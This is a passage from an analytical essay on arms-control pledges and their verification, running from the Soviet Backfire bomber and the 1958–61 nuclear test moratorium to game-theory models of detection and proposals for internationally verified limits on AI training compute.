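Rivals spy on each other whatever they have promised. The United States would have counted Backfires at Kazan even without Brezhnev's statement, because it wanted to know how many there were. A side that breaks its pledge may therefore be caught even if neither side opens its factories to inspectors.

The Carter administration made a similar argument for SALT II, which also relied on satellites and intercepts. In February 1978 it told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that some cheating might go undetected, but that if any cheating was big enough to alter the nuclear balance, the United States would discover it in time to respond. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978) reports this claim and disputes much of what the administration concluded from it.

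How much the argument helps depends on what a state has promised. American analysts could count Backfires almost exactly, but The Space Review recounts that American agencies disagreed about whether the aircraft was a strategic weapon. The Soviet SS-20 missile raised a similar problem. The Soviets tested it as an intermediate-range missile and encrypted the radio data from the tests. After decoding the data, American analysts came to believe the missile had flown with some 2,000 pounds of ballast. With fuel in place of the ballast, it could have reached another continent, the Heritage Foundation reports. The intelligence services did extremely well in that case, and they learned that the missile's range could change with little outward sign.

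A treaty can also protect verification. Critics could at least say that the encryption broke the article on interference with verification in the 1972 interim agreement on missiles. With only a promise about range, they would have no such article to cite.

The United States was also easier to watch than the Soviet Union. Adelman pointed out that Soviet officials could check their intelligence on the United States against American newspapers and Congress, while Washington had no such sources in Moscow. An American government was therefore more likely than a Soviet one to be caught breaking the same written promise.

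### The case against them

The Heritage paper's main example came from the first round of SALT. American negotiators wanted to stop the Soviet Union from replacing its light missiles with heavy ones, but the Soviets would not agree on a definition of "heavy". The United States then declared on its own that it would treat any missile significantly larger than the biggest existing light missile as heavy, and that it expected the Soviets to take this into account. The biggest light missile, the SS-11, had a volume of 69 cubic metres. By early 1975 the Soviets were replacing it with the SS-19, which had a volume of about 100 cubic metres. The paper concluded that nobody could realistically expect the Soviets to restrain themselves voluntarily where they saw a chance of advantage.

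That conclusion is broader than the example supports. The Soviets had told the Americans that they did not accept the statement, and the State Department conceded that the SS-19 did not violate the agreement. The episode shows that one government cannot create a promise by announcing what it expects of another. Brezhnev's pledge was different because he gave it himself.

The same paper also describes a case that points the other way. In 1976 the Soviet Union fell behind in dismantling 41 old missile launchers. It admitted the delay before the Americans raised it, agreed to hold back sea trials of new missile submarines until it caught up, and did so. But those launchers came under a signed agreement with a joint commission for handling complaints, and satellites could see them. A sceptic could fairly reply that Moscow admitted the delay for those reasons.

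Adelman was interested in parallel policies, but he also stated the sceptics' case. He wrote that a ban that open societies keep and closed societies break amounts to unintended unilateral disarmament. He was also unsure that exposure would deter violations. People had once assumed that no government would risk the public reaction to a discovered violation. But when Reagan reported seven cases of Soviet violations and probable violations in January 1984, the response at home and abroad was muted.

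Adelman was writing there about treaties, but his doubts apply at least as much to pledges. He could hold both positions because he had in mind steps that each side already had reasons to take, such as making its own forces less vulnerable. Such promises need little checking, but they also add little to what the parties would have done anyway.

George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom made this the central point of a 1996 article, which appears in the same collection as Lipson's. They were answering Abram and Antonia Chayes, who thought that states generally tend to keep their agreements and that many breaches are not deliberate. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom accepted that compliance was generally high, but argued that this was often because states write agreements that require little more than they would do anyway. They cared about an agreement's depth, meaning how far it moves a state from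 what it would otherwise have done. A state can easily keep to a limit of thirty bombers a year if its factory cannot build many more than that.

One of their examples concerns oil tankers. From 1954 to 1978, international rules limited how much oil a ship could discharge at sea, but discharges were three to thirty times the legal limit. New rules then required separate ballast tanks, which made discharges unnecessary. Ports could detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. Compliance became almost perfect, even though the tanks were expensive and took up cargo space. The new rules made a breach both easier to see and more expensive to commit, so it is unclear from this case how much each change contributed.

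Downs and his co-authors were less confident about arms control, where some agreements that looked deep had survived without any provision for enforcement. They said there was "no easy answer". Judging the depth of an agreement with Moscow would require knowing what the Soviet Union would have built without it, and the political system that would have made that choice no longer existed. The Chayeses thought that counting cases could not settle whether states generally keep their agreements. They started from the assumption that states do, which one could defend as plausible and useful but could not prove.

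Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whom Lamberth and Scharre quote, explain why states so often refuse inspection, which would seem to be the obvious remedy for all this. One side needs transparency to be sure that the other is complying, but what it sees may also reveal weaknesses it could exploit in an arms race or a war. An inspector who measures a bomber's fuel tanks will probably learn other things about the bomber. Schelling described the same difficulty in 1960, writing that authentic information about a country's strength might reveal more than that country could tolerate.

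When the drawbacks of inspection are too great, supporters of pledges can argue that a promise backed by ordinary spying is the best option available. Sceptics can reply that no sound bargain is possible in those conditions, and that a promise only hides this.

### The bargain as a repeated game

A simple game-theory model makes the disagreement more precise. In each period, two rivals each choose whether to keep a limit or secretly break it. While both keep it, each receives a benefit C per period. A side that cheats while the other keeps the limit receives T, which is larger than C. If the other side learns of the cheating, it permanently stops keeping the limit, and from then on each side receives only P per period, which is smaller than C.

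The discount factor, d, is the weight a government gives to the next period relative to the present one, so at d = 0.9 a benefit next period is worth nine-tenths of the same benefit now. A government gives the future less weight if it is impatient or expects to lose power or go to war soon. The detection chance, p, is the probability that the other side discovers a breach in the period when it happens.

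Consider a government thinking about cheating once. It gains T − C immediately. If the other side catches it, it loses C − P in every later period. The first of those losses counts for d, the next for d², and so on, and together they come to d(C − P)/(1 − d). The government has to multiply this by p, because it may get away with it. Restraint is worthwhile if the expected loss is at least as large as the gain, which gives the condition

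p ≥ (1 − d)(T − C) / (d(C − P))

The threshold is the same for a government that plans to cheat in every period until someone notices, since it faces the same choice each time.

For example, if T = 5, C = 3 and P = 1 (invented values), cheating gains 2. At d = 0.9 the future losses add up to 18, so a detection chance of 2 in 18, or about 11 per cent, is enough to keep both sides honest. At d = 0.5 they add up to only 2, so detection has to be certain.

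These numbers illustrate Schelling's argument that two governments that expect to be rivals for a long time do not need near-perfect knowledge of each other. The intelligence they collect anyway may be enough.

The sceptics' argument applies when p, the chance of detection, is zero. The expected loss from cheating is then also zero, so a government will show restraint only if it gains nothing by cheating. Some governments do gain nothing, perhaps because their own officials would refuse to cheat or because a free press would make cheating too damaging at home. Only those governments will keep a pledge that nobody can check.

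The model also supports the argument about depth, because the required chance of detection rises with the temptation to cheat. When T is barely larger than C, even a tiny chance of detection is enough, so a long record of compliance is little evidence of how well the same arrangement would work where cheating brought a larger gain.

Lipson reached a similar result without the algebra. He wrote that fear for its reputation makes a state keep its word only if that fear outweighs the immediate gains from breaking it, which depends on how heavily the state discounts the future. He pointed out that agreements are therefore weakest when a war or an economic crisis is near, because governments then care most about the present. This is a problem for pledges about weapons, since weapons are most likely to matter when war is near.

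In the model, the injured side always responds to a breach it discovers. The muted reaction to Reagan's report suggests this assumption is optimistic. If a discovered breach brings a response only half the time, the detection chance in the example has to double, from 11 to 22 per cent.

### False alarms

The model so far excludes false accusations. In practice, evidence is ambiguous, and a government may conclude that an honest rival has cheated. Let f be the chance of a false accusation in each period, and suppose that it ends the bargain just as a true one would. The required chance of detection then rises by f(T − P)/(C − P). With the same numbers as before, each percentage point of false accusations adds two percentage points to the required chance of detection. At d = 0.9, a false accusation rate of 5 per cent raises it from 11 to 21 per cent.

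False alarms reduce the value of being honest, because a government that expects to lose the bargain soon through someone else's mistake has less to lose by cheating now. Even if neither side ever cheats, a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm in each period ends the bargain after twenty periods on average, or after about ten if both sides make such mistakes independently.

A government worried about cheating might try to catch more of it by acting on weaker evidence. That would raise both p, the chance of catching a real breach, and f, the chance of a false accusation. In this example, it helps only if p rises by more than two points for every point f rises. A lower standard of proof probably would not have met this condition for the Backfire's range, because the answer depended largely on an analyst's starting assumptions.

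Accidents can do the same damage as bad evidence. Lamberth and Scharre recount that Britain and Germany both avoided bombing each other's cities early in the Second World War. In August 1940, German bombers went off course and hit central London. Britain bombed Berlin in return, and Hitler responded with the Blitz, ending the restraint on both sides.

A milder response would limit the harm from mistakes, but it would also deter less. For instance, the injured side could suspend its restraint for three periods. With the same payoffs and d = 0.9, this requires a 41 per cent chance of detection, even with no false alarms.

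Poor information can do harm even when neither side has accused the other of anything. Schelling imagined two countries that each felt safe as long as the other had no more than twice as many missiles. They could stop at a modest level if both knew the true numbers, but otherwise each might keep building to be sure it didn't fall too far behind. Writing in 1960, when Americans feared a "missile gap", he suspected that the Soviets might benefit from letting Washington learn the truth.

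### When cheating could be decisive

The gain from cheating has been modest in these examples, but it would be much larger if a breach gave one side a decisive lead. The table shows how the required chance of detection changes as this gain grows, with C = 3 and P = 1 throughout.

| Discount factor | T = 4 | T = 5 | T = 13 | T = 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6% | 11% | 56% | 100% |
| 0.7 | 21% | 43% | none is enough | none is enough |
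| 0.5 | 50% | 100% | none is enough | none is enough |

At T = 21, even a patient government will cheat unless it is certain to be caught immediately. Above 21, it will cheat even then, so better monitoring cannot preserve the agreement.

A decisive lead also weakens the penalty for cheating. The model assumes that a government that cheats falls back to P when the bargain ends, but one that has used the time to get far ahead may do much better. If it can expect 3 or more per period after the bargain ends, it loses nothing by being caught.

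How much a side gains by breaking a pledge depends partly on what both sides already have. Schelling thought that cheating was more dangerous in a world with few weapons, where a small secret stock could matter a lot. In his view, Americans reacted calmly to the first Soviet satellite because existing arsenals were so large that no single achievement could quite upset the balance. By this reasoning, a modest pledge between heavily armed rivals is easier to sustain than an ambitious one. The Soviet Union, for example, gained almost nothing from its two extra Backfires.

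Inspection can increase the temptation to break a bargain as well as the chance of detecting a breach. If inspectors learn where a rival is weak, their own country may gain more from a surprise build-up or attack. This is Coe and Vaynman's trade-off in the model's terms, and it means that more transparency does not always make a bargain safer.

### The facts in dispute

Much of the disagreement is about whether the other side would notice a breach in time. Suppose discovery is certain but slow, with T = 5, C = 3, P = 1 and d = 0.9. A government that can cheat for six periods before discovery still does better by keeping its word, but one that can cheat for seven does better by cheating. It is therefore useful to compare how fast a party can do the forbidden thing with how fast its rival can notice and respond.

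When the Carter administration reassured the Senate, it assumed that only large-scale cheating mattered and that such cheating would be visible. This is reasonable for a fleet of bombers, which takes years to build. It is less reasonable for a capability such as the SS-20's range, if a ton of ballast really was all that separated a permitted range from a forbidden one.

How much a government would gain from cheating is harder to establish, because governments do not publish this and may not know it themselves. Lamberth and Scharre conclude that arms control most often succeeds with weapons that are not especially valuable. This fits the model, but it also makes those successes poor evidence about arms control for especially valuable weapons.

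The remaining dispute is about legal form. Lipson argues that a treaty, which no outside authority can enforce, works by making a promise more public and more solemn, so that a state loses more of its reputation by breaking it. If this adds a penalty of 2 for a government caught cheating, the required detection chance falls only from 11 to 10 per cent at d = 0.9, but from 100 to 50 per cent at d = 0.5. Legal form should therefore help most when governments care little about the future, but a reputation is also worth least to them then, and the penalty may well be smaller than 2.

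The legal scholar Guzman found it puzzling that states so often choose non-binding forms and leave out monitoring, since both choices make their promises less credible. Lipson would answer that they want the freedom to leave. Lamberth and Scharre think legal status has had little effect on whether arms control succeeds, though they allow that formal agreements help clarify what each side expects. Matthew Bunn, in *Arms Control's Enduring Worth*, still saw a need for arms control negotiators at the end of the Cold War, when both blocs were already cutting their forces without agreements.

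Koremenos (2014) wrote that Lipson, and Downs and Rocke in earlier work, had said some cooperation was best left informal, but that to her knowledge no one had examined their claims systematically. A related study, *What's left out and why?*, uses a statistical model to predict which formal agreements would include penalties, then looks for those that don't, to study when states leave punishment to informal means. Even if making a promise legally binding adds to the consequences of breaking it, only a state that is caught faces them, so a treaty that nobody can check has the same weakness as a pledge.

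## The case for limiting what can be counted

A government that cannot tell what a rival's weapon can do may still be able to count the rival's weapons or measure its use of some essential input. Some specialists therefore argue that rivals should agree to limit these quantities instead of capability. For AI, the proposed limit is usually on the amount of computing, because large-scale computing takes chips, buildings and electricity that inspectors can look for. But developers learn to do more with the same computing every year, so a limit that restrains them today may not restrain them for long.

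### Counting bombers and measuring them

American analysts could count Backfires far more accurately than they could estimate the bomber's range, and an error in the count matters less. If the factory makes thirty bombers a year, an analyst who misses one has missed about 3 per cent of the output, while an underestimate of the range applies to every Backfire in the fleet. If the true range is close to the agreed limit, even a small error can make a permitted fleet look forbidden, or the reverse.

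A breach of a production cap builds up slowly. Under a cap of thirty bombers a year, a factory that secretly makes one extra each year takes thirty years to gain an extra year's output. At ten extra a year it takes three years, which is probably still long enough for a rival with satellites to notice and respond. By contrast, a developer that trains an AI model past a capability cap has completely broken the cap on the day training ends, and can then copy the model onto all its machines.

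A government can also show that it has destroyed surplus bombers by cutting them up in the open, where the other side's satellites can photograph the pieces. It has no comparable way to show that it has deleted a model, because a single hidden copy is enough to restore the model.

However, a production cap does not limit quality, so the Soviet Union could switch to a newer Backfire without raising production. Limiting a number makes most sense where the danger grows with that number, or where quality depends heavily on an input that outsiders can count. Supporters of compute limits think the quality of AI models depends on computing power in this way.

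### Computing as the thing to count

Multiplying the number of chips a developer uses by their speed and running time gives an estimate of the training compute. The usual unit for counting chips is the H100, an Nvidia AI chip, and a chip that is twice as fast counts as two "H100-equivalents". If each H100 sustains about 4×10^14 operations a second, a realistic rate for a long training run, then 10,000 of them take about nine and a half months to perform 10^26 operations, and 100,000 take about a month.

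A limit can apply to single training runs, for example by forbidding any run above 10^26 FLOP, which would not affect most of the industry. It can also apply to the number of chips a country makes or owns. A limit on chips is closer to Brezhnev's limit of thirty bombers a year, and it restrains every use of the chips, including running existing models.

With the same methods, more training compute produces a better model, but with steeply diminishing returns. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Anson Ho and colleagues combined results from 38 tests into one capability score. The best models had been gaining about 0.55 points a year on this scale, and multiplying training compute by ten adds roughly 0.39 points. By these figures, a developer that used ten times the permitted compute would get about eight months ahead of the normal pace of progress, and one that exceeded the limit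 by 3 per cent would get about three days ahead. These estimates are rough because the 0.39 figure rests on only three families of Meta's models, but they suggest that inspectors can tolerate fairly large errors in measuring compute.

Inspectors have to find a forbidden AI training run during the month or months it takes, because once it ends, the owner can copy the resulting model. The CIA could safely count Backfires once a year, because each extra plane added only one bomber to the Soviet force.

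### Accounting for declared chips

Inspectors checking on computing have to confirm what the declared chips are doing and look for undeclared ones. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) worked out how to do both for projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Their RAND working paper, *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, is based partly on interviews with 18 experts.

The accounting for a declared data centre resembles a financial audit. The owner reports every job the chips ran, with the code and data. Inspectors rerun parts of some jobs on a small cluster that both sides trust, to check the reported results. They also use power meters and similar sensors to estimate the site's total computing. If the reported jobs add up to much less than that total, the owner left some work out of the report.

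An unexplained gap in the accounts matters more when the cap is lower. In ninety days, 10,000 H100s can perform about 3×10^25 operations, so a 10 per cent gap could conceal a training run of 3×10^24. That run would be too small to matter under a cap of 10^26 FLOP, but it would be three times the limit under a cap of 10^24.

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of checking, each of which, if fully built, should be able to verify compliance on its own. Three are technical: security features inside the chips that log what the chips do, devices that tap the data passing between chips, and the power sensors with the reruns. The other three depend on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and espionage. Anyone trying to cheat would have to evade all six, which is much harder than evading one.

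So far this is mostly a plan. According to the paper, a determined state could probably get around the technical layers until engineers solve several open problems, such as how to recognise code written to fool a rerun. Governments could set up the layers that rely on people fairly quickly, but those work only if somebody involved is willing to talk or lies badly. The paper also acknowledges that inspectors might prove that a model used less computing than permitted without showing that the limit achieved its purpose.

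### Chips that nobody declared

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines eight proposals for international AI agreements and asks which part of each would fail first as violations came to require less computing power. Inspectors would have to prevent misuse of the chips they already monitor, track new chips from the factory, and find existing chips outside the system. Koopmanschap and Barten think the search for existing chips would fail first.

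Monitored chips are the easiest to control, because inspectors who remain in doubt can have the site's power cut off. New chips are also fairly easy to track. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the advanced processors, only three firms make the high-speed memory they need, and the Dutch company ASML is the sole maker of the most advanced lithography machines. Chip production isn't quite as concentrated as that of the Backfire, which was built at a single factory in Kazan, but it is concentrated enough for inspectors to start counting chips where they are made.

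Chips that have already shipped are difficult to account for. Of the world's roughly 20.2 million frontier AI chips, the research organisation Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them, but had identified the buildings housing only 15 per cent of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. If those chips performed like H100s and were gathered in one place, they could reach 10^26 FLOP in three days.

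How easily a data centre can be spotted from above depends mainly on how it gets rid of heat. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large water-cooled machinery, which looks odd on a building of only 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 can use air-cooled units like those on hospitals and supermarkets, and 100 H100s fit in a shipping container. In the one open test cited here, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones.

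One analysis of public imagery concludes that sites remain mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody is trying to hide them. If somebody is, the analysis cannot rule out hidden sites of between 10,000 and 100,000, though hiding 100,000 would be difficult. Intelligence agencies may well do better, since they are not limited to public imagery.

Four of the eight proposals would ban training above a specified limit. One sets it at 10^24 FLOP, another at 10^25 and two at 10^27. A lower limit gives inspectors much less time to find a hidden site. A site with 1,000 H100s, which satellites would probably miss, needs almost eight years to reach 10^26 FLOP but only 29 days to reach 10^24. The proposal with the lowest limit would also monitor groups of as few as 16 H100s, far too few for satellites to detect.

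### When the same computing buys more

Developers keep finding better training methods and data, so they need less compute each year to reach a given level of capability. If the amount they need falls by a factor of g every year, then after t years a training run at a fixed limit reaches a capability that would have taken g^t times as much compute at the start. To hold capability constant, governments would have to divide the original limit by g^t.

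If the limit is 10^26 FLOP and g is 3, a run at that limit is worth nine times as much after two years, so the limit has to fall to about 1.1×10^25 FLOP. If g is 6, the run is worth 36 times as much and the limit has to fall to about 2.8×10^24 FLOP.

Estimates of g differ too much for anyone to responsibly write one into an agreement. For some time 3 or 4 seemed a reasonable figure. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post revised in February 2026, lists three estimates in that region, though one is a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and another is based on the falling price of using models rather than the compute needed to train them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, relying on research from 2024, gives a range of 2 to 6. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) pooled four estimates for training and running AI systems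 and arrived at about 2.5, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5.

Work on more recent models suggests a higher figure. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that g is 6, with a plausible range of 1 to 50. The calculation depends on how much capability a developer gains from extra compute alone, which varies with the models used. Two early families of Meta's Llama models imply that g is 4 or 5, while a later family implies 20.

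Anson Ho's best guess, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, is now 10, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. He reports published ranges from 1.1 to 300 and says his own guess might change from day to day. The data are poor because companies seldom disclose their training compute and models soon score nearly full marks on any one test.

The highest of these figures comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours halting work on superhuman AI. The post measures the yearly fall in the minimum compute needed to match an existing level of AI capability. Depending on the averaging method, the fall is 16-fold or 60-fold, and the author expects about 20-fold for the coming year, with a range from 2 to 200. A government would need to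 know something close to this rate, since a limit meant to hold AI at today's level has to stop people from reaching that level with less compute later on. Some of them will do so by training on a stronger model's output, which can save a lot of compute.

The table applies these figures to a limit that starts at 10^26 FLOP and shows how soon a hidden site with 1,000 H100s could reach the lowered limit.

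| g | Whose figure | Limit after two years | Time for 1,000 hidden H100s to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | Tadepalli | 1.6×10^25 | 15 months |
| 3 | older estimates | 1.1×10^25 | 11 months |
| 6 | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 2.8×10^24 | 80 days |
| 10 | Epoch AI | 1.0×10^24 | 29 days |
| 20 | MIRI | 2.5×10^23 | 7 days |

A fixed limit on training compute would still slow capability growth. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that with training compute held constant, better methods would add about 0.3 points of capability a year, a little over half the usual pace. The range is wide, from 0.1 to 0.5 points. A fixed limit therefore works more like a loose pledge about pace than a cap on capability, and nobody can say in advance what pace it allows.

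### Whether a limit would slow efficiency too

These calculations assume that methods would keep improving at the same rate under a limit, which may be wrong because some improvements help only at large scale. Hans Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with older and newer designs for *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). Epoch AI reports that the newer design needed 6.3 times less compute than the older one at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times less at 3×10^16. Developers who kept increasing their compute would have seen efficiency rise each year without inventing anything new.

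Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes that the measured efficiency gains would have been much smaller if compute had not been growing. Tadepalli attributes all but a factor of 2.6 of the nearly 7,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023 to changes whose value depends on scale. The remaining gain is about 9 per cent a year. At that rate, governments would have to lower a limit of 10^26 FLOP only to 8.4×10^25 after two years.

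It would be risky to count on a limit slowing efficiency growth to 9 per cent a year. Gundlach and colleagues ran their experiments at no more than 10^18 FLOP and extrapolated the results to 10^23. They also left out better data and the later stages of training. Ho points out that models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, which better data would explain more easily. A limit would probably slow efficiency growth somewhat, but is unlikely to slow it that much.

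### Computing spent when a model is used

Compute can improve a model's answers after training as well as during it. A "reasoning" model works through a problem at length before it replies, which uses more compute for each question. On three tests of mathematics and science, such models did as well as non-reasoning models trained with ten times as much compute, according to MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*. If that held for every task, a training limit of 1.1×10^25 FLOP would have to fall again, to 1.1×10^24.

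It probably does not hold for every task, and the gain from the first reasoning models will not recur every year. Some of the higher estimates of g already partly include it, so multiplying the two would overstate the problem.

In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord raised the general problem that a developer could train a model below the limit and then spend heavily on running it until it matches models above the limit. Ord thought this threatened the whole approach, but he also explained that many techniques currently stop helping beyond a certain point. Someone who ran a GPT-4-level model with 100,000 times the usual computing might waste most of it. In the revised version, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), he wrote more cautiously that the trend could "potentially undermine" such limits.

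Ord considered a fix that would cover some systems above a lower threshold as well as everything above 10^26 FLOP. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes a growing view among researchers that training compute can identify models that deserve a closer look but cannot support a whole system of control. A limit on chips would work better, because chips are needed to run models as well as to train them. But chips are also an imperfect measure. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when the computing power of its chips grew only 2.6-fold.

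### Lowering the limit, or limiting research

Koopmanschap and Barten assume that governments would have to lower the limit on a schedule as efficiency rises. But each reduction would allow smaller sites to violate the limit, and smaller sites are harder to find. At a g of 6, a limit that starts at 10^26 FLOP falls within two years to a level that 1,000 hidden chips can reach in under three months. Governments would therefore have to choose between a limit they can check and one that still restrains capability.

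Another reply is to slow efficiency gains. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) argues that a lasting halt would have to restrict research as well as chips, and lists 28 ways to verify such restrictions, from whistleblower rewards to automatic review of code. The number of people who can advance the field is probably in the tens of thousands, so monitoring them is conceivable, though unpleasant. Their experiments would be harder to monitor, because about half of the innovations behind two leading models needed fewer than eight H100s to develop, and no known method could find every group of chips that small.

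Researchers still have to try a promising idea at larger scale, where inspectors have a better chance of noticing. Scher also guesses that effort would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its present level if the research were a crime, and calls the guess speculative. As AI systems take over more of the work, inspectors will learn less from counting human researchers.

Tadepalli proposes efficiency as the target for a different purpose. He wants to know when AI research could begin to speed itself up without more chips or people. In his model, this cannot happen if efficiency grows slowly enough, however fast other capabilities improve. On his central estimate, cutting efficiency growth by about 6 per cent would be enough, which means holding it to about 2.4-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold. This amounts to a pledge to limit the pace of something even harder to measure than a bomber's range.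 Inspectors would have to tell those two growth figures apart, even though published estimates of the same quantity differ by a factor of ten or more.

### Settling for a warning

Mark Daley, who is responsible for AI at Western University in Canada, suggests a less demanding agreement in *Proving the Negative* (2026). The United States and China would each declare any training run above a set size in advance and let the other side monitor it, but neither would have to stop training. He calls this "a weaker bargain than a capability cap", but one worth having if both sides care more about avoiding a nasty surprise than about keeping secrets.

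In the repeated game, a warning shortens the time one side has to get ahead before the other reacts. Rising efficiency does less damage to this kind of bargain because nobody is relying on the threshold to limit capability, although increasingly powerful models would fall below it. Hidden sites remain as much of a problem as before. If inspectors learn of a run after its owner has trained and copied the model, Daley writes, they have information but no warning, so the chips would have to report on their use during the run.

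He is not especially optimistic. The data that reassure a rival also reveal how quickly a country can assemble computing power and which sites do military work, a version of the trade-off Coe and Vaynman described. A government that fears this will release less. Its rival's doubts then grow, and opponents of the agreement use them to demand more access. He recalls that in 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. They never agreed, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that needed inspection.

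Daley wants systems that release only what an inspector needs to know, and joint trials of them before negotiations begin. He admits that it is conjecture whether such systems could withstand a hostile state. His bargain also requires that neither side expect a short lead to bring a lasting monopoly, because a country that thinks it has a decisive lead has no reason to give warning.

### The objection that AI is not a weapon to count

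*Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) rejects the whole approach, calling it a "category error" to apply the logic of counting and capping to AI. A missile is a weapon wherever it is, but the same AI model can draft a legal brief and then a fraudulent email, and no inspector would see any change in the inventory. According to a note at the end of the article, Claude, Anthropic's model, largely wrote the section containing this argument, and Dodge and Hochberg edited it.

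The point about inventories is a stronger argument against limits on what people use a model for than against limits on training, which apply whatever the model is for. But because AI is a general-purpose technology, limiting training means giving up more. The Soviet Union gave up very little by keeping to thirty bombers a year, whereas a country that limits its chips also gives up some medical research, commercial software and much else. It therefore has more to gain from cheating, so the chance of detection must be higher to keep both sides honest. A ceiling that affects only the few largest training runs requires countries to give up less, at least until governments have to lower it.

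The paper also says that neither chip-hours nor trained models are "amenable to inspections or ceilings". This is hard to reconcile with its recommendation that the United States and its allies deny chips, manufacturing tools and cloud computing to China and other adversaries. For that to work, someone has to know where the chips are, just as under an agreement. A defender of the paper could answer that export controls do not depend on an opponent's honesty. Even so, the paper's own examples show how porous the controls are. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips, and a Reuters review found at least eleven Chinese entities trying to access such chips through cloud services.

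Their political argument is stronger. They expect American courts to make American companies obey a treaty, and the Chinese Communist Party to make sure Chinese companies break it. They also think Beijing would welcome limits because it is behind. Adelman said much the same about open and closed societies in 1984. Counting chips narrows this gap in compliance only if it works on a party that wants to cheat. It probably doesn't work for chips already hidden in small sites, but it has a better chance with chips not yet made, as long as so few companies can make them. Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that the West's hold on the supply chain has a half-life of five to ten years.

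## Arms pledges made outside any treaty

Brezhnev's promise about the Backfire was one of several arms pledges that governments made outside any treaty. Four others separately limited nuclear testing, the production of bomb material, the deployment of short-range nuclear weapons, and the range of an ally's missiles. The first three had no inspectors, and the text of the fourth is still secret.

### The nuclear test moratorium, 1958–61

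In early 1958 the Soviet Union called on the United States and Britain to join it in halting nuclear tests, and at the end of March it announced that it was stopping its own. This put Washington under great political pressure, according to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified American records. Before deciding whether to stop testing too, President Eisenhower and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, agreed with the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, to hold a conference of scientists on how to detect tests.

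The United States and Britain stopped nuclear testing on 31 October 1958. Time's *Nuclear Tests Stop* reported that they promised to hold off for a year, on condition that the Soviet Union set off no explosion that Western monitors could detect. The promise therefore depended on something the two governments could know. American laboratories had hurried through a series of small tests in Nevada just before the deadline. The Soviet Union fired two more shots in early November, but the Western governments kept to their halt.

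The three governments were also negotiating a permanent ban, but could not agree on inspections. According to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, the Soviet Union had vastly exaggerated how many nuclear weapons it could deliver and feared that inspectors would discover this. Without inspectors, each side could still detect most explosions in the atmosphere, because they scatter radioactive debris over long distances, but small underground tests were much easier to hide.

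The testing moratorium restrained the United States. Time reported in 1959 that it was seriously hindering research on compact weapons with less fallout. The Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission, which built the weapons, objected when Eisenhower extended the halt by two months. At the end of that year he declared the country free to resume testing, but promised to give notice first. Khrushchev had promised not to test unless the Western powers did. France, which had made no such pledge, tested its first bomb in February 1960, which Moscow could use as an excuse to resume.

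On 1 September 1961 the Soviet Union began a series of about fifty nuclear tests, including two in October that American officials estimated at thirty and fifty megatons. According to Realtime1960s' *Khrushchev Blames West for Soviet Nuclear Tests*, Khrushchev said that Western threats of war over his proposed German peace treaty had forced him to test, and that his government had acted "with an aching heart". The United States conducted a small underground test in Nevada two weeks after the first Soviet test. Schelling had written a year earlier that the sanction against either side resuming tests was that the other would resume too. The United States did so, as he expected, but the prospect had not deterred Moscow.

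The Soviet Union had prepared to resume nuclear testing, and the United States had not. Realtime1960s' *U.S. Resumes Atomic Testing with Underground Blast in Nevada* quotes President Kennedy's complaint that Moscow had resumed "without warning but after a great deal of preparation". American officials could date that preparation only roughly, and only after testing had resumed. In a discussion recorded in *Foreign Relations, 1961-1963, Arms Control and Disarmament*, Herbert Scoville of the CIA estimated that the Soviet Union had probably been arranging the logistics since the spring of 1961, but that the heavy build-up in the north had probably not begun until July. Design work had continued vigorously since 1958, throughout the moratorium.

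None of this preparation broke the promise, which covered only explosions. Even if American analysts had understood the build-up in July, they would have had about two months' warning. The United States did not begin its own large series of atmospheric tests until the following April. Glenn Seaborg, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, said in the same discussion that his scientists would struggle to test effectively and quickly enough underground. A panel led by the physicist Hans Bethe reported that the Soviet Union was catching up in many respects, according to Time's *Decision to Test*.

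The Soviet Union thus left the bargain with a head start, which made American retaliation a weaker penalty. Better detection of explosions would have made no difference, because Moscow tested openly.

Seaborg worried most that a treaty would leave the same gap, and that the Soviet Union might start testing again after several more years of preparation. Kennedy therefore said the United States would insist on inspections for test preparations as well as monitoring of the tests themselves. Inspectors might have noticed ships and equipment gathering at an Arctic test site, but it is hard to see how they could have policed design work, which physicists can do on paper.

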